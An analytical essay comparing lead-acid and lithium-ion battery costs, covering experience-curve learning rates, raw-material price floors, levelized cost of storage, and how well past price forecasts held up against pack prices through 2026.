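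The rate also does not drop smoothly from level to level. The chart of lithium-ion curves includes 18650 cells at 19%, well below the 30% for finished consumer batteries and slightly below the 21% for vehicle packs. Nykvist and Nilsson's series, a second one for vehicle packs, has a rate of 9%. Kittner and colleagues attribute the high rate for consumer batteries to a shift from cylindrical cells to cheaper flat ones, but cylindrical cells have cost less per kilowatt-hour on average. Different data sources are at least as likely an explanation.

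Adding a few years of data can change the learning rates too. The worked examples in Schmidt's appendix still use 16% for vehicle packs and 12% for home systems, which apparently date from before he added the newest prices. The current rate for packs is 21%, outside the earlier estimate's error range of plus or minus 4 points.

### Do all storage technologies end up at the same price?

For the 2017 paper's best-known result, Schmidt and colleagues extended each technology's curve to the point where the world has installed 1 terawatt-hour (TWh, or 1,000 gigawatt-hours) of it. They found that installed stationary systems would then cost $340 ± $60 per kilowatt-hour, and battery packs $175 ± $25, whatever the technology. Schmidt told Chemistry World that no technology had a "fundamental advantage" in capital cost.

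If that is right, the technology companies build most will become the cheapest, and an early lead in sales could matter more than chemistry. Governments would have good reason to worry about which technology they subsidise first.

With newer data, the agreement became looser. Schmidt's thesis gives $200 to $450 for systems and $110 to $200 for packs, compared with $280 to $400 and $150 to $200 in the paper. The ranges below show the effect of uncertainty in the learning rates:

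| Battery and use | Price at 1 TWh | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid modules | $175 | $144–213 |
| Lithium-ion vehicle packs | $111 | $94–131 |
| Lead-acid home systems | $316 | $163–614 |
| Lithium-ion home systems | $319 | $213–477 |
| Lithium-ion utility systems | $204 | $123–340 |

The two home systems end up within $3 of each other, but the lead-acid forecast is too uncertain for this to be strong support for the claim. Schmidt's ranges imply that the world had installed only about 0.3 gigawatt-hours of lead-acid home systems by the end of the data. Reaching 1 TWh would take nearly twelve more doublings, and the forecast covers them by extending a line through only four points. With the wider error range for a sample of four, the price at 1 TWh could be anywhere from about $70 to almost $1,400.

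Similar prices for installed systems would also be weak evidence that the batteries cost the same, since most of the price is for things other than the battery.

The $175 for lead-acid modules is an estimate of a past price, not a forecast. The industry passed 1 TWh before 1989, so Schmidt ran the curve backwards to find the price at that point. The comparison therefore sets a past lead-acid price against forecast prices for younger technologies.

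The choice of 1 TWh makes a large difference as well. Lines with different slopes can only meet at one point, and these two meet at about 0.2 TWh. Extending Schmidt's central rates in both directions gives:

| Cumulative capacity of each battery | Lead-acid modules | Lithium-ion vehicle packs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 TWh | $203 | $247 |
| 1 TWh | $175 | $111 |
| 10 TWh | $151 | $50 |

At 0.1 TWh the lithium-ion pack costs more than the lead-acid battery, and at 10 TWh it costs a third as much. Similar prices at 1 TWh therefore don't support a forecast that the two will keep costing about the same.

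### The raw-material floors

Schmidt checked his projections against the cost of raw materials. He multiplied the weight of each material in a kilowatt-hour of storage by its market price, using the lowest, average and highest prices of the previous ten years where he could find them.

Average raw material costs for the two batteries are almost identical, at $54 per kilowatt-hour for lead-acid and $55 for lithium-ion with a manganese-based cathode. Lead and lead oxides account for $45 of the lead-acid figure. Other lithium-ion chemistries, calculated with a separate model, range from $42 to $62. Cheaper raw materials therefore can't explain why lead-acid batteries were less expensive than lithium-ion ones for so long.

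Material costs range from $16 to $100 for lead-acid but only from $50 to $59 for lithium-ion. The lithium-ion range is narrow partly because data are missing. Schmidt had only one price each for the manganese cathode material and for the graphite and carbon, which together make up $39 of the $55. Those prices therefore stayed fixed in his calculation, however much they varied in the market.

The floor also depends on what counts as a raw material. Schmidt used battery-grade lithium carbonate and specially processed graphite, which make up most of his lithium-ion figure. He notes that an earlier study by Wadia and colleagues started from less processed forms and put the cost of the active materials at about $1 per kilowatt-hour. Companies that refine lithium or shape graphite can become more efficient too, so a floor based on their current prices could fall.

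Schmidt adds that labour, overheads, warranties, profit and similar costs typically make up less than 20% of the final price of mature electrochemical storage. This is hard to reconcile with lead-acid data, in which Matteson and Williams found that non-material costs made up at least 41% of the cost. At 41%, $54 of materials implies a battery costing at least $92, compared with about $68 if other costs are 20%.

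Both figures are still well below the $175 for lead-acid modules, and the projected prices of the other technologies also exceed their average material costs. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that their price range was "not infeasible". This modest wording is appropriate because the check could only rule out prices below material costs, and a lead-acid price of $250 would also have passed.

The check does show a problem further into the future. Schmidt's curve for vehicle packs gives $71 in 2030 and $38 in 2040, and the 2040 price is below the cost of materials for even the cheapest lithium-ion chemistry he examined. He accepts that such prices would require cheaper commodities, more energy from the same materials or different ingredients. Cell makers have achieved all of these before, but the experience curve alone gives no reason to expect them to do so again.

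### How much do the remaining objections matter?

Schmidt and Kittner's group label every curve with its level of assembly, and in slides for an International Energy Agency event, Schmidt advised analysts to state which components a cost figure includes. Labels prevent a reader from mistaking a module for an installed system, but they don't make the two comparable. Schmidt describes the price of lead-acid modules as falling well within the range for transport packs, even though a pack includes parts that a module lacks.

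They also concede that Wright's law was meant for production costs, not prices. Strong competition since 2014 may have pushed vehicle pack prices down faster than costs, which would make the estimated learning rate too high. They defend using prices by arguing that forecasters have used price curves successfully for other products, including solar panels and inverters.

Schmidt also compared his results with 35 years of learning rates for energy technologies. Nearly two-thirds of those rates lie between 10% and 25%, as do eight of his eleven. This makes his results look plausible as a set, but it gives little support to the rate for lead-acid modules, which is one of the three outside that range. Solar panels are also a poor precedent for lead-acid modules, because solar prices fell through many doublings of production, while lead-acid prices rose and fell with the price of lead over only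 a few doublings.

Another difficulty with separate curves is that progress in one technology can lower the cost of another. A company that makes home batteries can buy cells that became cheaper through car production, but on the curve for home systems the saving will appear to come from experience with home systems. Schmidt suggests this may be why Tesla was already selling a home battery for about $500 per kilowatt-hour in 2017, when his curve for such systems did not fall to $429 until 2030. Lead-acid home systems could also use cheaper inverters, but not the cheaper lithium-ion cells.

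## Is a kilowatt-hour of lead-acid worth the same as one of lithium-ion?

Comparing two batteries by price per kilowatt-hour of capacity is fair only if a kilowatt-hour of capacity is equally useful in each. A lead-acid battery usually delivers less of its stated capacity on each charge, can be recharged fewer times, and wastes more of the electricity used to charge it. But it is worth more as scrap and is less of a fire risk.

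Viswanathan, Mongird and colleagues (2022), in *2022 Grid Energy Storage Technology Cost and Performance Assessment*, give figures for both batteries. They work mainly at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. The lithium-ion battery here is the lithium iron phosphate type (LFP), and the installed costs are for 100-megawatt systems in 2021:

| | Lead-acid | LFP |
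|---|---|---|
| Installed cost per kWh, 4-hour system | $447 | $385 |
| Installed cost per kWh, 10-hour system | $409 | $356 |
| Depth of discharge, 4-hour system | 68% | 80% |
| Cycle life at that depth | 1,634 | 2,400 |
| Round-trip efficiency, 4-hour system | 73% | 83% |
| Calendar life | 12 years | 16 years |

Depth of discharge is the share of a battery's capacity drawn in a cycle. Round-trip efficiency is the share of the charging electricity that the battery returns, and calendar life is how long the battery lasts even if its owner hardly uses it.

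LFP is better than lead-acid on every row, including installed cost. The table also understates LFP's cycle life. Both cycle counts stop when the battery can hold only 80% of its original energy. Lead-acid batteries need replacing at that point, but Viswanathan and colleagues expect an LFP battery to keep working until it is down to 60%, which roughly doubles its cycle count.

### Depth and speed of discharge

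Lead-acid makers usually state the capacity that a battery delivers over 50 to 100 hours. Faster discharge reduces this to 61% of the stated capacity over two hours, 71% over four and 86% over ten. Viswanathan and colleagues reduce the figures for short discharges a little further to allow for ageing. They also cap the depth of discharge at 80%, because lead-acid batteries deteriorate if they stay nearly empty for long. To get one kilowatt-hour over four hours, a buyer therefore needs 1.47 kilowatt-hours of lead-acid capacity, compared with 1.25 of LFP.

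Counting only the capacity that the owner would use, instead of the full capacity, can double a battery's quoted price per kilowatt-hour. For the laboratory's previous assessment, *2020 Grid Energy Storage Technology Cost and Performance Assessment*, Mongird, Viswanathan and colleagues (2020) received a price of $471 per kilowatt-hour for lead-acid batteries. That price was based on the half of the capacity that the owner would use. Per kilowatt-hour of full capacity, the same batteries cost $236.

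Owners can make a lead-acid battery last for more cycles by discharging it less deeply, but they gain little energy by doing so. Viswanathan and colleagues fitted this curve to test data, with D as the depth of discharge:

cycles = 1,072 × D^(−1.097)

Multiplying both sides by D gives the energy that each kilowatt-hour of capacity delivers over the battery's life:

lifetime energy = 1,072 × D^(−0.097)

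The second exponent is close to zero, so lifetime energy barely depends on depth. Reducing the depth from 80% to 20% raises the number of cycles from 1,370 to almost 6,300, but lifetime energy rises by only 14%. The owner also has to buy four times as much capacity to get the same energy from each cycle.

LFP benefits far more from shallow use. At 30% depth of discharge, it delivers 2.5 times as much energy over its life as it does when fully discharged each time. Few owners could use all of that energy, because it would take 32,000 cycles, or 88 years at one a day, and the battery would fail from age before then.

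### From capacity to energy delivered

Dividing the price of a battery's capacity by the energy it delivers over its lifetime gives a rough price for each kilowatt-hour delivered. Mongird and colleagues put cheap 12-volt lead-acid modules at $171 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, including racks, with a life of 739 cycles in four-hour use. Lead-acid systems built from large single cells cost about $235 but last more than twice as long, partly because their lead grids are thicker. For lithium-ion batteries containing nickel, manganese and cobalt, they give $185, and they consider the cost difference from lithium iron phosphate (LFP) negligible at system level. They assume LFP lasts 2,000 cycles.

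| | Lead-acid modules | Lead-acid single cells | LFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery price per kWh of capacity | $171 | $235 | $185 |
| Depth of discharge | 67.1% | 68.1% | 80% |
| Cycle life | 739 | 1,634 | 2,000 |
| Lifetime energy per kWh of capacity | 496 kWh | 1,113 kWh | 1,600 kWh |
| Battery price per kWh delivered | $0.34 | $0.21 | $0.12 |

The modules cost the least per kilowatt-hour of capacity but the most per kilowatt-hour delivered. Combining figures for different products can easily give the wrong cost. For example, the price of single cells ($236), the cycle life of modules (739) and a depth of discharge of 70.6% give $0.45 per kilowatt-hour delivered, but no battery in the assessment has all three properties.

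Simple division ignores charging costs and treats energy delivered in ten years as equal to energy delivered tomorrow. The levelized cost of storage (LCOS) deals with both. Schmidt, Melchior and colleagues (2019), in *Projecting the Future Levelized Cost of Electricity Storage Technologies*, define it as:

LCOS = [I + Σ (Mₙ + Cₙ) ÷ (1 + r)^n + V ÷ (1 + r)^(N+1)] ÷ [Σ Eₙ ÷ (1 + r)^n]

I is the initial investment, N is the system's life in years and r is the discount rate. In year n, the owner spends Mₙ on operation and maintenance and Cₙ on charging, and the battery delivers Eₙ of energy. V is the cost of disposal, which is negative if the scrap is worth more than it costs to remove. The result is the average price at which the owner would have to sell the stored electricity to break even. The formula discounts energy as well as costs because the owner has to wait for the income from future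 sales.

If a battery delivers the same energy E every year, and maintenance and disposal are left out, the formula reduces to:

LCOS = P ÷ (E × A) + p ÷ η, where A = [1 − (1 + r)^(−N)] ÷ r

P is the price of the battery, p is the price of charging electricity and η is the round-trip efficiency. Suppose the owner runs one cycle a day, pays 5 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity and uses a discount rate of 8%. LFP then lasts 5.5 years and delivers 292 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt-hour of capacity, and A is 4.30:

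LFP: 185 ÷ (292 × 4.30) + 0.05 ÷ 0.83 = $0.15 + $0.06 = $0.21

Single-cell lead-acid lasts 4.5 years and delivers 249 kilowatt-hours a year, and A is 3.64:

Lead-acid: 235 ÷ (249 × 3.64) + 0.05 ÷ 0.73 = $0.26 + $0.07 = $0.33

The same calculation gives $0.46 for the modules. Lead-acid's lower efficiency adds less than a cent, because the electricity is cheap. Most of the difference comes from price, depth of discharge and cycle life. These totals omit inverters and installation, which both batteries need, so the percentage gap between complete systems would be smaller.

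### Scrap value and safety

Recyclers pay for lead, and Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that an owner recovers 10% to 12% of the batteries' initial price. For single cells at $235 per kilowatt-hour, that is about $26. Discounted over 4.5 years, this payment lowers the levelized cost by 2 cents, which closes about a sixth of the gap with LFP.

Owners of LFP batteries had to pay recyclers 50 to 70 cents a pound in 2021. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the batteries weigh 4.42 pounds per kilowatt-hour, which would make the bill $2 to $3 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. That weight must be too low, since it is about half that of the lightest lithium-ion cells in Ziegler and Trancik's database. But even a bill two or three times as large would add less than a cent to each kilowatt-hour delivered. PNNL's later online *LCOS Estimates* leave out decommissioning because the data differ so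 much between technologies, and this probably removes lead-acid's advantage in scrap value.

The installed price already includes part of the cost of safety. The organic liquid in lithium-ion batteries is flammable, so they need more fire protection and testing than lead-acid ones. Mongird and colleagues therefore allowed contractors a markup of about 15% at each of three stages for lead-acid, and 20% for lithium-ion. Compounded over the three stages, the higher markup makes an installed system about 14% more expensive than the lower one would. These figures exclude insurance, which may strengthen the case for lead-acid at sites where a fire would be especially costly.

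### How many cycles does a lead-acid battery last?

The lead-acid result depends heavily on cycle life, and the published figures differ widely. The Consortium for Battery Innovation (2022), an industry body, reports that lead batteries for energy storage currently last 4,000 cycles at 80% depth of discharge, while Viswanathan and colleagues use 1,370 at the same depth. With 4,000 cycles, single lead-acid cells would cost $0.07 per kilowatt-hour delivered before discounting, compared with $0.12 for LFP.

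But lithium-ion manufacturers report long lives too. Viswanathan and colleagues average their figures and get 4,550 cycles for LFP at 80% depth, which would lower its cost to $0.05. They don't use this as their main estimate because manufacturers often extrapolate from short tests and run several cycles a day, which gives the battery little time to age. LFP is cheaper whether we use industry figures for both batteries or laboratory figures for both. Lead-acid is cheaper only if we combine an optimistic figure for lead-acid with a cautious one for LFP.

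Independent tests could settle some of this. *Testing of Lead Batteries for Long Duration Applications* (Thomsen, Viswanathan and Crawford, 2026) describes a PNNL programme that puts manufacturers' lead batteries through repeated ten-hour discharges. Some of the first batch have already reached the end of their lives. The team found that it could extend cycle life by changing the range of charge over which the batteries operate.

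The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL, 2025) estimates lower current costs for lithium-ion systems than it did in its 2023 edition, so the 2020 and 2021 prices used here probably make LFP look more expensive than it now is.

### Batteries that are seldom used

A backup battery may discharge only a few times a year. Cycle life then hardly matters, because the battery will grow too old before it wears out. What matters is the yearly cost of having usable capacity ready:

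yearly cost = (price ÷ depth of discharge) ÷ A

Cheap lead-acid modules do much better on this measure, especially if the discharge is slow. Over ten hours, Mongird and colleagues allow a depth of 81.9%, so usable capacity costs $209 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $231 for LFP. At a discount rate of 8%, the yearly cost depends on how long each battery lasts:

| Battery | Calendar life | Yearly cost per usable kWh |
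|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid modules | 12 years | $28 |
| Lead-acid modules, always fully charged | 5 years | $52 |
| LFP, 2020 estimate of its life | 10 years | $34 |
| LFP, 2022 estimate of its life | 16 years | $26 |

With the 2020 lifetimes, lead-acid is about 20% cheaper than lithium-ion. It stays cheaper up to roughly 70 discharges a year, but with more frequent use its modules wear out too soon. With the 2022 lifetime for LFP, lithium-ion is slightly cheaper even when it is rarely used.

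The five-year row is a problem for lead-acid because many backup systems keep their batteries full. Viswanathan and colleagues cite one study that found a life of five years for batteries in uninterruptible power supplies, and another that found 14 years for batteries on a maintenance charge at the same temperature. A data centre's choice could depend on which study is closer to its own conditions.

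Very long discharges should also favour cheap lead-acid. A system that takes 100 hours to empty can't complete many cycles in a year, so Viswanathan and colleagues expect that a cheaper lead-acid battery with a shorter cycle life would lower the levelized cost at that duration. They still find that every kind of battery costs far more to install for this than underground compressed air or hydrogen.

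### Lifetime cost in twelve applications

Schmidt and colleagues extended the comparison to nine storage technologies and twelve uses, from trading electricity to restarting a power station after a blackout. They projected investment costs from experience curves. To estimate the probability that each technology would be the cheapest for a given use, they ran the levelized cost calculation 500 times for each technology and year, varying the inputs within their uncertainty ranges.

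In the 2015 results, pumped hydro and compressed air were cheapest for most uses, but both need suitable geography. Without them, lead-acid and sodium-sulphur batteries were cheapest for most uses with up to 300 cycles a year, except for discharges longer than a day, where hydrogen was cheaper. Above 300 cycles, lithium-ion, flow batteries and flywheels were cheapest.

Schmidt and colleagues expected lithium-ion to be the cheapest option for most of the twelve uses by 2030, having overtaken all other batteries on cost. They expected its advantage to be particularly strong below 300 cycles a year, where lead-acid had been competitive.

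The number of cycles per year affects levelized cost more than the choice of battery does. In 2015, the cheapest technology cost $150 to $600 per megawatt-hour for uses with at least 300 cycles a year, and $1,000 to $3,500 for uses with 50 to 100. For uses with ten or fewer, the cost was projected to stay above $1,500 even in 2050. Readers can therefore learn little about a battery from a levelized cost quoted without the number of cycles.

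In their forecast, Schmidt and colleagues assume that each technology captures the whole future market for stationary storage. This favors lead-acid by crediting it with cost reductions from production that will probably never happen. But they also hold efficiency and lifetime at present levels, which puts lead-acid at a disadvantage. They found that better performance could make lead-acid cheaper than lithium-ion for some uses in 2030 if lithium-ion did not also improve. That condition is hard to believe, given how much companies spend on lithium-ion research.

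### The five-cent target

The US Department of Energy wants long-duration storage to cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour delivered. For a ten-hour lead-acid system, Babinec puts the levelized cost at 42 cents in 2021 and 38 cents in 2030 without extra research. PNNL's slightly different method lowers the 2030 estimate for the same system by 6 cents, to 32 cents.

The target is demanding. If a lead-acid battery lasts 12 years and completes a cycle at 80% depth every day, each kilowatt-hour of capacity delivers about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. At 5 cents each, they would bring in $175. Even with free charging and no discounting, that is less than half of what the whole installed system cost in 2021, which was $409 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. A longer cycle life therefore can't be enough on its own. The system's cost must also fall by more than half, or the system must last well beyond 12 years.

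Babinec's team simulated thousands of combinations of the industry specialists' research proposals. Most of the results fell between 9 and 11 cents. The best tenth fell between 7.5 and 9.7 cents, still at least 50% above the target.

Ma and Wu are building an online tool in their 2026 work for the department that calculates levelized cost for different lead batteries and patterns of use. They list several ways to reduce this cost, including deeper discharge, adding new batteries to an ageing system, and charging when electricity is very cheap or negatively priced, as can happen in Texas and California. Investment makes up 92% of the levelized cost in their example, so free electricity could save at most 8%, and electricity prices would have to be negative to save more.

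### Should energy density count?

Ziegler and Trancik took a different approach to the limits of price per kilowatt-hour. Buyers of phones and cars also want small batteries, so they counted energy density (energy per litre) as part of what a cell provides:

price per service = (price ÷ energy capacity) ÷ (energy density)^h

The weight h sets how much density matters. When h is zero, the measure is the ordinary price per kilowatt-hour. When h is one, doubling the density is worth as much to the buyer as halving the price.

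To track energy density, they collected records of 1,716 cells and took the 98th percentile for each year. That figure rose from about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 to over 700 in 2018. When density is given a weight of one, lithium-ion's annual improvement between 1992 and 2016 rises from 13.1% to 17.1%, and its learning rate rises from 20.4% to 26.6%.

Ziegler and Trancik acknowledge that any weight is arbitrary without a survey of buyers. Their two results imply that density grew by about 4.8% a year, which makes it possible to calculate the rates for other weights:

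| Weight on density | Annual improvement | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1% | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 15.1% | 23.6% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 26.6% |
| 2 | 20.9% | 32.3% |

The choice of weight can add almost eight percentage points to the annual rate, so 17% is better read as an illustration than a measurement. The 17% figure also combines average prices with the density of nearly the best cells, so the adjustment is too large if the typical cell improved more slowly than the best ones.

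For a battery that stays in one place, the right weight for energy density is probably close to zero. Density still has some value, because bulky batteries need more containers and cables. Mongird and colleagues put the container, cooling and fire protection at about $33 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $185 for the battery. If doubling the density halved that $33, the total would fall by 7.5%, equivalent to a weight of about 0.11. The annual improvement would then be 13.5%. Installed prices already include the savings on containers, so an analyst who uses them should not add even this much.

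Ziegler and Trancik suggest that batteries designed for stationary use might become cheaper faster, because engineers would no longer have to make them small. However, higher energy density accounted for nearly half of the savings in Ziegler and colleagues' breakdown of lithium-ion costs, so dropping the size requirement might also remove a source of savings.

Comparing the adjusted 17% for lithium-ion with the 3% for lead-acid would exaggerate the gap between them, because only the lithium-ion figure is adjusted for density.

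### What longer-lasting batteries do to the trends

For grid storage, cycle life matters more than density. If the price of capacity falls by a fraction d each year and the lifetime energy from each kilowatt-hour of capacity grows by a fraction c, the price per kilowatt-hour delivered falls by s:

1 − s = (1 − d) ÷ (1 + c)

| Yearly growth in lifetime energy | Lead-acid, capacity price falling 3% | Lithium-ion, capacity price falling 13% |
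|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 14.7% |
| 4% | 6.7% | 16.3% |

Including a 4% annual gain in battery life more than doubles lead-acid's rate of cost decline but raises lithium-ion's by only a quarter, because lead-acid's trend is slower to begin with. If engineers put more effort into making lead-acid batteries last than into making them cheap, capacity prices would not reflect most of their progress.

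PNNL's earlier assessment gave an installed cost of $356 per kilowatt-hour for a ten-hour lead-acid system, the same as for LFP, according to pv magazine's *DOE offers an energy storage strategy, publishes detailed technology cost estimates* (2020). The laboratory then switched from modules to single cells, so the 15% increase to $409 in its 2022 assessment does not compare the same product. The price of battery capacity rose by 37%, but the price per kilowatt-hour delivered, before discounting, fell by 39%, so a trend line through the two capacity prices would point in the wrong direction.

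The rate at which either battery's life has improved is unknown. Ziegler and Trancik left cycle life out of their measure because they found too few comparable records of how lithium-ion cells lose capacity. PNNL's assumption for LFP rose from 2,000 to 2,400 cycles between its two assessments because the laboratory had obtained new test data, so the increase doesn't show how quickly the batteries themselves were improving.

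For lead-acid to match a 13% annual decline, with no gain in lithium-ion's life, the lifetime energy from each kilowatt-hour of its capacity would have to grow by 11.5% a year, or 14-fold over 24 years. A battery that now lasts 1,634 cycles would have lasted about 120 at the same depth of discharge when the period began, which is hard to believe because companies had already been using lead-acid batteries in forklifts for decades.

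## How well have forecasts built on these rates done?

The 3% rate for lead-acid comes from prices up to 2005, and the 13% rate for lithium-ion comes from prices up to 2016. Later prices can therefore test forecasts based on these rates.

### The price record to 2026

The longest series, for lithium-ion cells, joins Ziegler and Trancik's prices to later ones from BloombergNEF and the consultancy Avicenne Energy. Our World in Data's *The price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by 99% since 1991* covers the years to 2024. IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* puts the price at about $9,200 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 and $78 in 2024, an average decline of 13.5% a year.

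Cell prices have fallen at least as fast in recent years as they did before. In an older version of the series, from Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97%*, the price fell from $7,500 in 1991 to $181 in 2018 (both in 2018 dollars), or 12.9% a year. Multiplying the $181 by the ratio of the newer series' 1991 price to the older one's gives roughly $220 in 2024 dollars, so the price fell by about 16% a year from 2018 to 2024. This estimate is approximate because the data source changes along the way.

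The usual source for the price of complete packs is BloombergNEF's yearly survey, which began with prices for 2010. Its December 2026 edition gives an average of $117 per kilowatt-hour, up 5% from 2025. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) lists the 2025 price as $111, while the survey's 2025 edition gave it as $108. The difference is inflation, so comparing the two editions' headline figures, $108 and $117, gives a rise of 8% instead of 5%.

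| Year | Average pack price per kWh, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|
| 2010 | $1,515 |
| 2016 | $375 |
| 2023 | $151 |
| 2024 | $121 |
| 2025 | $111 |
| 2026 | $117 |

The 2010 and 2016 prices are the published $1,474 and $365, each raised by 2.8%, the difference between $108 and $111. The 2023 and 2024 prices are calculated from the declines that Energy-Storage.news reports, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

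Since 2010, pack prices have risen in only two years, 2022 and 2026. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) attributes the 2022 rise to a spike in raw material costs, and the 2026 rise to strong demand for grid storage, more expensive materials, new Chinese taxes and North American tariffs.

The price of batteries for stationary storage changed much less steadily. It fell by an average of 45% in 2025, to $70, which BloombergNEF called the sharpest drop of any segment. In 2026 it rose by 23%, to $89, while the price of electric car packs rose by only 2%. Over the two years, stationary packs still became cheaper by an average of about 18% a year.

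### When did lithium-ion become cheaper than lead-acid?

The date when lithium-ion batteries matched lead-acid on price depends on which lead-acid battery one compares. For grid storage, the two prices met around 2020. Mongird and colleagues put lithium-ion batteries at $185 per kilowatt-hour that year, between cheap lead-acid modules with racks ($171) and large lead-acid cells ($235). In their figures, a ten-hour system cost the same to install with either type.

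If the cheap lead-acid modules had kept getting 3% cheaper each year, they would have cost about $147 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, before adding five years of inflation. Stationary lithium-ion packs, which BloombergNEF also prices as racks, cost less than half as much that year.

Lead-acid car batteries are harder for lithium-ion to beat on price. Babinec's market average for 2020 was $80, or about $100 in 2025 dollars. Stationary lithium-ion packs cost roughly $127 in 2024 and $70 in 2025, so their price fell below that average between those years. The average lithium-ion pack across all uses still costs more, at $117. The $80 average includes both finished car batteries and industrial cells, so this date is less precise than the one for grid storage.

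Some buyers had switched long before. German households had almost stopped choosing lead-acid batteries by 2016, presumably because they also valued longer life and deeper discharge.

Koh and Magee remarked that they saw no consistent trend towards another battery overtaking lead-acid on energy per dollar, but their data stopped in 2005, about 15 years before the prices met. If lead-acid had been getting 3% cheaper each year and lithium-ion 13.1%, and their prices were equal in 2020, lithium-ion would have cost about five times as much as lead-acid in 2005, and the ratio would have been halving roughly every six years. Koh and Magee were right about which battery was cheaper in 2005, but they missed how quickly the gap was closing.

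### A test from 2016 to 2025

According to McCarthy (2026), in *Chart*, the average price of a lithium-ion pack fell from $365 in 2016 to $108 in 2025, or 12.7% a year. The table applies four published rates to the 2016 price. The two rates for packs come from Nykvist and Nilsson's 2015 study of electric cars.

| Annual decline | What the rate was measured on | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast ÷ outcome |
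|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Lead-acid batteries, 1950–2005 | $277 | 2.6 |
| 8% | Packs from leading car makers, 2007–2014 | $172 | 1.6 |
| 13.1% | Lithium-ion cells, 1992–2016 | $103 | 0.95 |
| 14% | Packs across the car industry, 2007–2014 | $94 | 0.87 |

A forecast that used lead-acid as the reference class would have put the price more than two and a half times too high. One using the 13.1% rate for lithium-ion would have been off by only 5%. Nykvist and Nilsson had trusted their 8% rate more than their 14% rate, but the 14% rate proved much closer.

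The near-perfect result for 13.1% is partly luck, because that rate is for cells and the test uses packs. If the other parts of a pack had become cheaper more slowly than cells, the forecast would have been too low even with cells exactly on trend.

The forecast's accuracy also depends partly on hindsight, because Ziegler and Trancik did not publish their central rate until 2020. Someone choosing in 2016 among the 25 cell series they later collected could have picked any rate from 4.8% to 23% a year, giving a forecast anywhere from $234 to $35.

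McCarthy does not give the dollar year of the $365. It appears beside the $108 from the 2025 survey, so both are probably in 2025 dollars. If the $365 were in 2016 dollars, it would be about $490 in 2025 dollars. The forecast would then be $138 at 13.1% and $372 at 3%, so the forecast at the slower rate would be even less accurate.

The choice of final year matters more. The 13.1% forecast was almost exactly right for 2024 ($119 against an actual price of $117, in 2025 dollars) but well below the price for 2026 ($92 against $117, in 2026 dollars). Extending the period by one year, to 2026, reduces the measured decline since 2016 from 12.7% to 11.0% a year. A forecast based on a 3% annual decline would still have been further off, at $277 for 2026.

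People test forecasts of lithium-ion prices because the batteries became cheap, and this choice favours forecasts that assumed fast cost declines. A forecaster in the 1960s who expected nuclear power to become steadily cheaper would have done badly. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows that the cost of nuclear power rose by a factor of two or three.

### Forecasts that named a price

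In 2017, Schmidt and colleagues used their experience curves to project that in 2030 vehicle packs would cost $117 per kilowatt-hour and installed utility systems would cost $461. If those figures are in 2015 dollars, they equal about $160 and $630 in 2025 dollars.

Both projections were far too high. Packs for battery-electric cars cost $99 in 2025, and the average pack across all uses had already fallen to $139 in 2023. For complete systems, *Cost Projections for Utility-Scale Battery Storage* (Cole, Ramasamy and Turan, 2025) estimates that a four-hour installation in the United States cost $334 in 2024. That is below the projected $461 even without correcting for inflation, and six years early. Schmidt later raised his learning rate for vehicle packs, so a low rate probably explains part of the error.

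Cole and his colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies) had to correct their own forecasts in the same direction. Their 2025 projections are closest to the low case in the laboratory's 2023 edition.

Forecasts have also been too low. In December 2025 BloombergNEF expected the average pack price to fall 3% in 2026, to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). The actual price was about $114 in the same dollars. The forecast was 8% too low, a much smaller error than Schmidt's, but it arose in a single year, and the price rose instead of falling. BloombergNEF had expected the spread of cheap LFP batteries to outweigh more expensive raw materials. Instead, demand for grid storage grew so fast, especially in China, that LFP cells became scarce.

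The largest overestimate of progress would have come from applying the rate of decline for battery cells to the cost of storage in the United States. At the cell rate of 13.1% a year, storage costs would have fallen by 57% since 2020. The investment bank Lazard found that they rose by roughly 27%, according to ESS News' *Battery storage costs up 27% since 2020, says Lazard* (2026). If Lazard's figures are not adjusted for inflation, general price rises account for most of that increase and the real cost hardly changed, which is still far from a 57% fall. Lazard measures the levelized cost, which also depends on interest rates, tariffs and other factors unrelated to cell manufacturing.

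### How wide should the range be?

All of these forecasts would have been more useful with a realistic range around them. The error of a fitted trend line is a poor basis for that range because a regression assumes that each year's departure from the line is temporary. A price far above trend this year would be expected to return close to it next year.

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of price as a random walk with drift instead:

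y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the price in year t, μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock. A shock in one year raises or lowers the price in every later year. The forecast for τ years ahead therefore starts from the latest price, not from the trend line:

forecast of y_(t+τ) = y_t + μ̂ × τ

where μ̂ is the estimate of μ from past data.

The 2026 price rise shows how much the choice between the trend line and the random walk matters. The trend line, falling 13.1% a year from 2016, reaches $92 in 2026 and $80 in 2027. A forecaster who trusted it would expect packs to fall from their actual 2026 price of $117 to $80 in one year, a drop of almost a third. The random walk gives a 2027 forecast of $102.

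Forecast errors have two sources. Each coming year adds a shock with standard deviation K, so τ years of independent shocks add a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also uncertain. With m past yearly changes its variance is K²/m, and an error in μ̂ is multiplied by the number of years ahead. Together:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ²/m term, which comes from not knowing the trend, is small at short horizons but makes up most of the forecast variance once the horizon τ is longer than the record m. In a thirty-year forecast from ten years of data, it accounts for three-quarters of the variance.

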